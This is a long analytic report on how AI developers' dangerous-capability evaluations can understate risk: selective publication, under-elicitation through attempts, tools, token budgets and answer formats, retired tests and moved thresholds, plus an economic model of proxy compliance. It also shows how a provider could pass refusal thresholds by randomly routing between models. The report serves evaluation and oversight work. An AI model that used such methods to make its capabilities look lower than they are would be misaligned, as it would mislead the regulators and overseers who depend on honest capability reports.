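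### A ratio that ignores how the result was chosen

Some statisticians object to likelihood ratios for a different reason. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. She argues that popular methods called Bayes factor tests can fail this requirement. These tests compare how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses, and the result is the same whether the researcher ran one planned analysis or searched through many for a good one.

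The objection is serious when applied to AI. A developer could test five versions of a prompt and publish only the lowest score, and a reader who treated that score as the only one would compute a reassuring ratio. The remedy is to consider every step from the model to the published report, including the choice of what to publish. The 80 percent in the example has to be the chance that a dangerous model ends up with a clean report by any route, and dropping unfavorable results raises that chance. It is unclear whether anyone can estimate it without knowing about the dropped results.

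Mayo also objects that the two hypotheses may leave out possibilities that matter. One white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it strongly favors the claim that 90 percent of swans are white over that one. But it hardly tests the 90 percent figure, since a white swan could easily turn up if only half of all swans were white. Dangerous capability tests can lead to the same mistake. A low score may make it very unlikely that a model matches a professional virologist, but provide little evidence about whether it can get a determined novice past the two hardest steps. A reader who considers only whether the model is safe or as good as an expert will be too easily reassured.

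### Why a developer may stop at the paperwork

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, offer an economic model of why a developer might neither publish the catch rate of its tests nor test hard enough for that rate to be good. Sociologists who study decoupling explain empty paperwork by the need to look legitimate, sometimes without anyone having planned it. Burnat and Davidson's model assumes only that a company compares costs with benefits.

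The model has a vendor that sells an AI system and a customer that builds the system into its business. The vendor moves first and chooses auditability, t, and substantive effort, e. Auditability is a number from 0 to 1 for how far outsiders can inspect the system through documents, logs and access. Substantive effort makes the system less harmful. The customer sees both, decides whether to buy, and chooses how much to monitor the system afterward, m. It buys only if t reaches a required minimum, such as one set by a procurement or certification rule. If harm then occurs, a regulator can impose a penalty only when there is usable evidence.

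The vendor's payoff is

U = aB − c(t) − c(e) − λF × q × (p + Δ)

Here a is 1 if the customer buys and 0 if it does not, and B is what the sale is worth. The costs c(t) and c(e) grow faster the further the vendor goes. The last term is the expected penalty: the size of the penalty, λF, times the chance of harm, q, times the vendor's exposure to enforcement. The chance of harm is θ − e, where θ is the risk if the vendor makes no effort, and it cannot fall below zero. Exposure has two parts. Δ comes from independent audits that the vendor cannot restrict, and p is the chance that the vendor's own openness and the customer's monitoring turn up evidence:

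p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

The constants α and β set how much evidence each unit of auditability or monitoring yields. Without auditability or monitoring, p is zero. As they increase, p rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and never reaches 1.

The main result is that the vendor sets t, its level of openness, exactly at the required floor. It would lose the sale with a lower t. With a higher one, it would pay for more openness and give the regulator more evidence without improving its chance of a sale. Better documents do lead the customer to monitor slightly less, but not by enough to make up for the added evidence.

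More effort lowers the chance of harm and so reduces the expected penalty. The vendor adds effort until the next bit costs more than it saves. If evidence is unlikely to surface, a penalty is unlikely too, so the vendor stops early. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance, in which the vendor meets the auditability floor exactly but puts in less effort than would be best for society.

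### The worked example

Burnat and Davidson set the initial risk θ at 0.6, the floor at 0.2 and every other constant in the formulas at 1. With these numbers, the best effort for society is 0.6, which removes the risk entirely. They then vary the switching cost s (how hard it is for the customer to change vendors) and the independent audit exposure Δ.

| Setting | s | Δ | Auditability t | Monitoring m | Effort e | Chance of harm |
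| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High switching costs, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower switching costs, no independent audit | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lower switching costs and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The required documents alone yield evidence 18 percent of the time (1 − exp(−0.2)). Anything more has to come from monitoring or audits.

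Monitoring is worth the customer's money only if the customer can act on what it finds, by leaving or by winning compensation. The model divides that recourse by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost. When s is 9, the customer keeps a tenth of its recourse and hardly monitors, so the chance of evidence rises only from 18 to about 21 percent. The vendor's effort is 0.23, slightly above 0.21 because the vendor also benefits when a safer system gives the customer less reason to look.

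With a switching cost of 1, the customer keeps half its leverage. It monitors more than three times as much, the chance of evidence rises to 26 percent, and effort rises to 0.33, still little more than half of the best level. Even with no switching cost, the equations give an effort of only about 0.39.

An independent audit with a Δ of 1 directly raises the vendor's exposure above 1, so each unit of effort up to 0.6 saves the vendor more than it costs, and the vendor removes the whole risk. The customer stops monitoring because there is no harm left to find. A weaker audit that brings exposure to about 0.42 is also enough, since the documents supply the other 0.18. In this example, that holds whatever the switching costs.

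Auditability is 0.20 in every row. Someone comparing the three vendors by their documents would see no difference between the one whose system does no harm and the one whose system has a 37 percent chance of causing harm.

### The four levers

Burnat and Davidson compare four ways to raise effort. Independent audit rights add Δ, and portability standards, which make it easier to change vendors, lower s. Mandatory incident reporting adds an expected penalty, equal to the penalty for reported incidents times the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in a usable form. Liability tied to outcomes penalizes the harm itself and doesn't separately require evidence that the vendor might control.

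They call audit rights the strongest single lever. The equations support this mainly in comparison with portability, which works only through the customer's monitoring and so can't raise effort above 0.39 in the example. Reporting and liability enter the vendor's calculation in the same way as audits, and with every other constant at 1, an exposure of 0.42 from any of the three would be enough. The choice among them depends on practical weaknesses that the formulas take as given. Audits can be for show, and companies can fail to report incidents. Burnat and Davidson point out that under the European Union's revised product liability directive, the victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

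Severe harms raise a problem that their model leaves out. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so if a catastrophe costs many times its assets, even perfect liability would make it pay for only a fraction of the damage. Incident reporting is also a poor fit for events that must not happen even once.

### How well the model fits capability testing

For dangerous capability evaluations, the vendor is the AI developer, the floor is a reporting standard, and auditability is roughly what the model report discloses. Effort would be the depth of the testing and whatever the developer does about the results. The model then predicts that the developer will write a report that only just meets the standard, and will do only as much testing as it expects someone to check.

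Effort is the part of the model that fits least well here. In the model, effort directly reduces harm, and so reduces the expected penalty. Testing reduces harm only if the developer acts on the results, and a high score can cost the developer time and money, so deep testing is less attractive than effort is in the model. However, a developer may have other reasons to test deeply, such as caring about catastrophe for its own sake or fearing for its reputation. Burnat and Davidson leave reputation out, and note that repeated dealings could either discipline a vendor or make symbolic compliance a habit.

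Customers also provide less of a check here, because someone who buys an AI model to write software has little reason to test whether it could help a stranger make a pathogen. If the customer loses nothing from the harm, monitoring in the formal model falls to zero and effort settles at 0.18, however easy it is to switch vendors. Portability then has no effect, so any improvement has to come from the other levers.

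The model represents documentation as a single number, so it does not distinguish paperwork that reveals weak testing from paperwork that does not. This favors reporting rules. In the case with high switching costs, raising the documentation floor from 0.2 to 0.4 lifts effort from 0.23 to about 0.35, because α is 1 and every page adds evidence. If α were zero, so that the required documents revealed nothing, effort would drop to about 0.09 at any floor. A standard could therefore grow longer every year without changing behavior if a shallow tester could fill in the added items truthfully at no risk.

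The effectiveness of audits is also an input. The third row of the table shows what happens if independent auditors create an exposure of 1, but it isn't evidence that real auditors do. Burnat and Davidson write that a ceremonial or captured audit would add little to Δ. How close outside auditors of AI developers come to an exposure of 1 depends on their access and their freedom to publish.

For anyone trying to learn from a report, the model's most important omission is uncertainty about the risk θ, which everyone in the model already knows. The model therefore can't represent a report lowering an outsider's estimate of the risk from 30 percent to 27. Burnat and Davidson assumed a known risk to separate the shortage of evidence from the problem of hidden information, and they mention a version with private knowledge as an extension.

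*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models a provider that knows more about its system than the regulator does. The regulator sees only the system's behavior on a limited sample. It charges an entry fee and offers licenses that let a provider earn more or less depending on the test results. Ideally, providers that break the rules expect to lose money and stay out, while those that follow them expect a profit and enter.

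Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if the rule's set of failing evidence distributions is closed and convex. In particular, a random mixture of two failing systems must also count as failing. Checklists often violate this condition. Suppose a rule requires a service to refuse at least 60 percent of dangerous biology requests and at least 60 percent of dangerous hacking requests. One model refuses all the biology requests and 40 percent of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Each model fails one requirement. A provider that sends every request to one of the two at random refuses 70 percent of both kinds and passes without improving either model. A regulator can prevent this by treating mixtures as failures, but will then reject some providers that comply.

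The random routing in this example does make the service refuse more evenly, so whether it is evasion depends on whether the rule was meant for the service or for each model. The result also concerns rules about measured outcomes, which process-based standards avoid setting, and Singh and colleagues tested it on fairness and on misleading patterns in data, not on dangerous capabilities. Still, it undermines the assumption that requirements that can each be enforced separately can always be enforced together.

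Nobody has yet estimated Burnat and Davidson's model from data, and they describe their numbers as illustrative. They propose testing it by checking whether, after outsiders gain real access, developers' own results move closer to those of independent evaluators and spending on safety work rises. They warn against simply comparing industries with and without such access, since the riskier industries may be the ones that get it.

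## How testing can be shallow behind a complete report

Whether a test catches a dangerous model depends on many small decisions by the people who run it. A developer can describe each decision truthfully and still leave readers unable to tell how much it lowered the score.

| Choice | What the report would typically state | What a reader would need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | The score is an average over ten runs | How often at least one run succeeded, and whether a user could tell which one |
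| Tools | The model had access to various tools | Which tools it had in this test |
| Safeguards | Testers used a version without safeguards where available | Which tests used that version, and how often the model refused in the others |
| Prompts and agent software | Testers refined the prompts after studying failures | How long they worked on them, and whether anyone else got a higher score |
| Token, step and time limits | Each task had a limit of 150 steps and two hours | How many failures hit the limit, and whether scores were still rising there |
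| Answer format | The questions were multiple choice | Whether the format leaves room for a better model to score higher |
| Fine-tuning | Testers evaluated the release version | Whether anyone trained the model for the dangerous task |
| Testing period | Testing took place before release | How many days it took, and on which version |

Several examples below are from spring 2025 and involve OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Today's models are far stronger, so those scores are only of historical interest, but developers still face the same choices. The measurements of token limits are more recent and include models released as late as April 2026.

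### Counting attempts

RE-Bench, a benchmark from METR, gives an AI agent machine learning problems that take a human expert several hours. A score of 0 matches a poor starting solution and a score of 1 matches an expert's. Google DeepMind used five of the seven problems as its only test of Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability to do AI research, and at first reported a score of about 0.15. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), revised on 9 May, reports 0.73 for the same model because Google recalculated the result using METR's method. That method allows an agent 32 hours in total, for example as 43 runs of 45 minutes, and on most problems counts the best run.

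If an agent scores 0.73 in one run out of ten and 0.09 in the other nine, its average score is 0.15, but its best score across 43 runs will be 0.73 about 99 percent of the time.

The higher figure matters only if the user can recognize the best run. On most RE-Bench problems the agent can see its own score, so a company using the agent for research could keep the best of 43 runs. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen gets no such score and may lose weeks on each failed attempt.

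Google kept its conclusion after the score changed, and the revised card still put the model at roughly 10 to 30 percent of expert performance. Google later explained that it had set its alert threshold above human performance because it expected AI systems to match people on short, self-contained problems sooner than on real research.

Anthropic counted attempts in two ways in its 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most of the cybersecurity tests, it counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in any of 30 attempts. On 42 hard software tasks, it averaged over single attempts, and the model solved 23 percent, below the threshold of 50 percent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who analyzes AI companies' safety tests, objected to the averaging in a 2025 post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. Anthropic had once planned to count such a task as passed if a model succeeded once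 in ten attempts, reasoning that a model with a 10 percent success rate could probably be improved easily. Stein-Perlman thought relying on a single attempt was unreasonable, but added that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed.

The choice matters in another test from the same card, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to remove near-duplicates from a dataset. It did well enough in 4 of 30 trials, or 13 percent, below Anthropic's threshold of 20 percent. An agent with that success rate has about a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Outsiders can calculate this because Anthropic published the trial counts.

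Averaging over people raises a similar problem. Anthropic gave volunteers 12 hours to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It had decided in advance that an average score of 80 percent would be a sign of dangerous capability. Its own staff averaged 27 percent without Claude and 57 percent with it, but one staff member scored 91 percent. Anthropic wrote that even the best plan made with Claude contained mistakes that would cause it to fail, which is a fair reason to discount the 91 percent score. But participants got no advice on using their tools, so the average also depends on how well they already knew how to use an AI model.

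*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at AISI, in which six models could submit up to 999 answers per run on five benchmarks. Resubmission raised the share of problems solved on every benchmark, from 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not.

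In dangerous capability tests, the higher figure is the better guide for cybersecurity, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit works. For biology the lower figure is probably closer, but even that may be too high, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct answer, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong one.

### Tools and safeguards

Withholding tools had the largest effect of any choice discussed here. Meta concluded from its CyberSecEval 2 tests that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defense. According to Stein-Perlman, when other researchers reran the tests and let the model use tools and reason step by step, the score on one test rose from 5 to 100 percent. In CyberSecEval 3, Meta listed the missing tools and reasoning as a limitation but kept the old method. A reviewer with a checklist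 would have given the later document more credit, although the testing was no better.

General statements about tools can also hide exceptions. In its section on biological risks, Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had access to various tools in automated evaluations, but it later noted that the model had no search or bioinformatics tools for LAB-Bench, a set of questions on laboratory skills. The exception made little difference here because Anthropic already considered the benchmark too easy to rule out danger.

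Google disallowed internet access for security reasons and dropped two RE-Bench problems and five hacking challenges that needed it. This was reasonable, since an agent practicing attacks over a live connection could damage real systems. But a real attacker would have a search engine, so Google's result applies to a weaker attacker.

Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of its model for biology tests "when available", so that refusals would not lower the scores. This version lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did not say which tests had to use the ordinary model. Readers would need the number of refusals on those tests, since 20 refusals in 100 questions could lower the score by up to 20 points.

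### Prompts and agent software

Anthropic also ran four of the RE-Bench problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24, and its predecessor, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that many people called Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same problems. Anthropic described the difference between the two models as within the noise, but the difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times as large.

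Anthropic wrote that because of "internal infrastructural differences" its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores", and that it aimed to reduce those differences. Stein-Perlman called this obfuscation and argued that Anthropic should have discussed METR's result. If Anthropic's agent software or prompts were worse, its low scores meant little. But Stein-Perlman had not investigated how METR calculated its figure.

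The calculation could explain much of the gap, since Google's score rose almost fivefold when Google corrected it using METR's way of combining runs. If Anthropic averaged its runs, some of its shortfall came from the averaging and the rest from other causes, such as weaker agent software. An outsider cannot tell how much of the 0.30 each explains. Either way, a user who can run the agent many times and pick the best result would get more out of the model than Anthropic's figure suggests.

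Records of individual runs sometimes show under-elicitation directly. Anthropic wrote that in simulated computer networks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to stop after extracting only part of the target data, so it failed tasks that required all of it. A user who noticed this would tell the model to continue. The software that McFadyen and colleagues used automatically prompts the model after each answer to refine its work or try something different.

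Google reported in an appendix that staff and AI tools looked at the best, median and worst RE-Bench runs and at least one attempt in each hacking environment, mainly to find formatting errors and cheating. This is more informative than the usual statement that testers refined their prompts by studying failures.

### Token, step and time limits

Testers limit how long an agent may work on a task because long runs cost money and uniform limits make models easier to compare. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks, an agent gets two hours and either 150 steps to break into a web application or 500 to move through an internal network. Reporting these limits is useful, but readers also need to know how many failures hit them. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, more than half of the failed trials ended in a timeout. The share was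 68 percent with one company's agent software and 18 percent with another's, and the time limit accounted for most of the performance gap between agent programs.

McFadyen and colleagues measured what larger limits are worth. They took the token budget that testers typically use for each benchmark and compared it with a much larger one. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the budget includes everything the model reads and writes.)

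| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

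The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The small gains show that testing with a modest budget isn't always shallow. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the typical budget. The result for TerminalBench depends on what counts as typical, because published budgets start at about 930,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent.

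Cybersecurity provides the strongest evidence that token limits can hide a dangerous capability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that all ten models tested on 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and that about 8 percent of the tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens before any model solved them. AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing long attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. On this range and a second one, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no plateau.

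When a model's success rate keeps rising with its token budget, the tester's choice of budget can decide whether the model crosses a danger threshold. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. It gave the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 percent at 50 million, which works out to about 5.4 points per doubling. If the danger threshold were 20 percent, this model would score about 17 percent with a budget of 10 million tokens, and the developer would report that it is below the threshold. With 20 million, it would score about 23 percent and cross the threshold. Either report would be accurate and would state the budget used.

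A developer that keeps the same token limit from one model to the next may look consistent while testing each model less thoroughly than the last, because newer models tend to gain more from a larger budget. AISI estimated how long a cybersecurity task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. For the best recent models, the estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had used the lower limit in earlier research and warned that it could understate what models can do.

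Results also depend on how testers divide the token budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that after a certain point, starting several new sessions helped more than continuing one long session. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks in which the agent changes its environment as it works. A report that gives only the total number of tokens therefore leaves out part of the elicitation.

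### Answer format

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, measures how well a model can fix problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, on which o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. When SecureBio ran that version, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, the models may have tied because the easier version was saturated, meaning that scores had reached a level where the test could no longer distinguish better models.

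OpenAI stated the format in its report, and it did not ignore established advice, because SecureBio published its recommendation only afterward. Even so, a reader would have concluded that o3 knew no more practical virology than o1.

Choosing the harder format does not remove the problem, because its lower scores look reassuring next to a fixed threshold or human scores from an easier version. Google's scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro came from the easier format, while the available expert scores came from the harder one, so comparing them directly would overstate the model's performance relative to the experts'. Readers need scores for people and models tested in the same format.

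### Fine-tuning and testing time

Fine-tuning can teach a model to perform a dangerous task it otherwise does badly, and can remove its tendency to refuse. Testers who skip it may underestimate what a determined user could do with the model, especially if the company lets customers fine-tune it or if someone steals it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, alleged in 2025 that the company had promised to test versions fine-tuned for dangerous tasks and had not followed through.

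In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened safety testing, giving some testers days when they had previously had months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. It also said that there was no agreed approach to fine-tuning, that its methods were the best it could do, and that it described them in its reports.

Automation works well for a fixed set of questions, which software can run and score overnight, but less well for work that depends on people. In Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, outside experts spent three days questioning the model about weapons, and a faster computer would not have shortened that by much. OpenAI might have struggled to fine-tune well because there was no established method, but Adler's complaint about the promise still stands. The company could have tried one method and published the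 result along with its doubts.

Companies short of time may also test an earlier version of a model than the one they release. Google ran its full set of tests on the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests on the May version. It disclosed this and explained that it sets its alert thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, so a somewhat better version would still be safe. That reasoning depends on the improvement being small. In 2026, AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed the Cooling Tower cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. AISI noted that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what the most capable AI can do.

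### Honest limits and bad faith

Full elicitation is expensive, but some of it costs less than developers might suggest. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. Running the 71 hacking tasks five times each would therefore cost about $3,550, which is trivial for a company that trains such models. Costs could be much higher for newer models or longer tasks. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, found that some hard challenges cost almost $100 per run. The larger expense is skilled labor, such as reading transcripts, building agent software and recruiting biologists. Cost is a reasonable justification for leaving out a fine-tuning experiment, but hardly for giving a model only one attempt at a short question.

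The need for secrecy is also a partial defense for leaving out details. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compare three spring 2025 reports, none of which gave full details of elicitation. They suggest that developers may have feared helping attackers or revealing something commercially valuable. That could justify withholding prompts and fine-tuning recipes, but the number of attempts, the token limit and the length of the testing period would help an attacker very little. Reporting of such limits had improved somewhat by March 2026, when AISI wrote that some organizations disclosed them but that the practice was "not yet consistent".

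A low score may also be correct, since models have weaknesses that no prompt will fix. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the four network challenges in 30 attempts at each, even with a full set of hacking tools. More tokens might have changed that, but the result gives no reason to think the testers held back.

Most errors in capability testing make models look safer, but that alone doesn't show bad faith. Accidents usually lower scores, so even careful teams will tend to make mistakes in this direction.

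Comparing safety tests with marketing benchmarks is more informative, though the result for Google is mixed. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Google drew several attempts and had the model choose among them, but its first RE-Bench score for the same model did not account for multiple attempts. This difference suggests unequal effort, although most of the other marketing scores in the card were also for single attempts. Google also published the higher RE-Bench score itself, which it would have had little reason to do if it were trying to hide the capability.

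A company's response to someone else's higher score is probably better evidence, because the company can no longer claim it didn't know. It may still have a good reason to keep its method, such as comparability with earlier results. Google recalculated its score with METR's method and published the result. Meta acknowledged the weakness in its tests but kept the method. Anthropic told readers that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not mention that METR had got 0.51 from the older model.

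## How unfavorable results stay out of the report

A developer that tests a model thoroughly can still publish a reassuring report if it is allowed to choose which results to include. Suppose it runs five independent tests, each of which flags a dangerous model half the time and a safe one 5 percent of the time. An outsider again starts out believing there is a 30 percent chance that the model is dangerous.

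If the developer must publish all five results, five clean ones are strong evidence that the model is safe. A dangerous model would produce them about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5), and a safe one 77 percent of the time (0.95^5). The likelihood ratio is 0.04, which lowers the outsider's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2 percent.

If the developer may drop flagged tests, the outsider learns only that every published result is clean. A dangerous model gets such a report 97 percent of the time, because it misses out only if all five tests flag it. A safe model almost always gets one too, so the chance of danger stays near 29 percent, although the developer did the same testing.

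Even the number of published results means little unless the outsider knows how many tests the developer ran. An outsider who sees three clean results and assumes there were no others would put the chance that the model is dangerous at 6 percent. If the outsider knew that the developer had run five tests and withheld only those that flagged the model, the estimate would be 86 percent. Real tests by one team overlap, so the actual figures would be less extreme.

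The developer may sincerely believe that the results it drops are mistakes. With five tests, a safe model gets at least one false alarm 23 percent of the time. Staff who think their model is safe will naturally look for a fault in the test.

### Tests that developers do not run or do not publish

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared the reports of seven developers in July 2025. It found no reported tests of biological, chemical or cyber capabilities for DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3 or Zhipu AI's GLM-4. These companies may not have run such tests, or may have run some without publishing the results.

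In its report on Llama 4, Meta wrote that experts had designed tests for chemical and biological risks, and that it had evaluated whether the model could automate cyberattacks and exploit security vulnerabilities. It published no scores or further details for either, so readers could not tell whether the results were good. The section on severe risks took up about one page, compared with 36 pages in Anthropic's report on Claude 4.

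Developers give reasons for some other gaps, so readers can at least see where the gaps are and judge whether the reasons are good. Anthropic wrote that it ran no chemical tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it was prioritizing biology, and that it relied on analysis by the British and American AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration ran the nuclear and radiological tests, and Anthropic does not publish the results. Anthropic also withheld some biological thresholds and scores as too sensitive, but gave its complete assessment to the outside partners who tested the model.

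Anthropic skipped its hardest hacking challenges because the model had solved only 4 of 13 medium ones. This saves effort, but it also means that weak elicitation on one test can cause another to be skipped. If a better prompt would have raised the medium score, the developer might never find out how the model does on the hard challenges, and would truthfully report that they were unnecessary.

### Replaced tests and changed thresholds

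A developer can also replace a test that went badly with a new one. Suppose the developer in the five-test example can replace each flagged test once and then publishes five clean results. A dangerous model has two chances to pass each test, so it gets five clean results 24 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. An outsider who knows about the replacements should put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 9 percent, while one who doesn't know will still put it at 2 percent.

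Test lists change between reports. Anthropic's tests of AI research ability for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included four problems from RE-Bench, on which METR had earlier got a much higher score from the previous model. The corresponding lists in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 do not include RE-Bench but include a second suite of internal research tests. The new suite may well be better, but outsiders cannot run it, and METR's disputed comparison disappeared along with the old test.

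In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic said that LAB-Bench, a set of questions on laboratory skills, was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. Anthropic did not repeat this warning for Claude 4, though it used the same four groups of questions and the same threshold, human-level performance on all four. Opus 4 matched or beat people on three groups but did much worse on the fourth, which is about reading figures, so a reader who applied the threshold would conclude that Opus 4 had not reached it. Anthropic still included LAB-Bench among the biology tests in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

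The missing warning made little difference for Opus 4, because Anthropic released that model under stricter safeguards anyway. It mattered more for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic described as nearing the human baseline. Anthropic had earlier taken the view that falling just short of that baseline was no evidence of safety. The omission may have been an oversight, since Anthropic described two other tests in the same card as saturated.

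One of the two was METR's data deduplication task, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had stayed below Anthropic's 20 percent threshold. Opus 4 succeeded in 33 percent of trials and Sonnet 4 in 28 percent, and Anthropic concluded that the test could no longer rule out that the models could do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

That conclusion is logically sound, because passing an easy test does not show that a model is dangerous. But if a developer counts every low score as reassurance and retires every test that produces a high one, no result can count against the model. The conclusion then rests on the remaining tests, which here included 42 hard software tasks. Opus 4 solved 16.6 of them on average and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4, both under half. Anthropic published all these numbers, so anyone can see that the case for safety had weakened, whereas a developer that simply removed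 the task would have looked more consistent.

The threshold also changed for the other saturated test, the Virology Capabilities Test. It went from consistent expert-level performance across all subfields of virology for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the average expert score of 22.1 percent for Claude 4. The lower threshold was more cautious, but even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it when the change was made, and the immediate result was that another test was retired.

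Developers can also choose which of two thresholds to mention. On a long virology task, Anthropic treated a score under 50 percent as ruling out the dangerous capability, one over 80 percent as indicating it, and anything between as requiring more evaluation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7 percent, and Anthropic called the result inconclusive. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent on two such tasks, which would also fall between the thresholds if the same ones applied, but Anthropic wrote that the model remained below the upper threshold.

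### Results for only one version of the model

Many developers test a model without safeguards to see what it can do, and test the version they release to see what it will do for an ordinary user. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, compared what developers had published about each version.

| Developer and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
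| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, for a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen | No | A few |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | No | No |

These models and the gaps in their reports are now old, but the comparison shows how much a developer can leave out by testing only one version. Refusals can hide what a model knows, and Bowen and colleagues point out that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 with no restrictions on the training data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Publishing only the results from tests without safeguards is a smaller problem for capability testing, but readers then cannot judge whether the safeguards work. Even these results can be unclear. Anthropic did not define "low-refusal", and Meta said it ran some cybersecurity tests without guardrails,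 although the models kept refusing.

Bowen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 answered 70 to 75 percent of the harmless questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45 percent. Both complied with fewer than 15 percent of the dangerous requests. A report limited to the dangerous requests would therefore have made the two models look alike, hiding a difference in knowledge that would matter if someone got around the safeguards.

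Outside evaluators had the same problem at the time because most tested only the versions with safeguards. This has since improved. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided both the final model and a version without safeguards.

### Summaries and late reports

A developer can publish a conclusion without the result behind it. Meta's whole public account of its weapons testing for Llama 3.1 was that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen and colleagues note that readers cannot tell which version Meta tested. Meta also did not say how large an uplift would count as "meaningful". A developer could write the same sentence after finding a 5 percent improvement or a 40 percent one, if it judged that figure too small to matter.

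Partial reporting can be fair. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on seven internal research problems but published results for only a couple of them, explaining that the problems belonged to a higher danger level than the one it was assessing. One published example included a run where the model beat the expert solution, so Anthropic had not just picked the most reassuring cases.

Automated checks do not catch this kind of omission. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that gathers published test results into a common format and measures how complete they are. One of its sources checks generated descriptions for accuracy but not for comprehensiveness, so an accurate field passes even if it leaves out the most important information.

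Results can also arrive too late to affect a release. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool built on o3, with a "medium" risk rating and promised to publish the system card later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" with a 17-page model card, and planned to publish a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google had a reason to wait because the model was still changing, but users already had access to it.

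### What outside evaluators may publish

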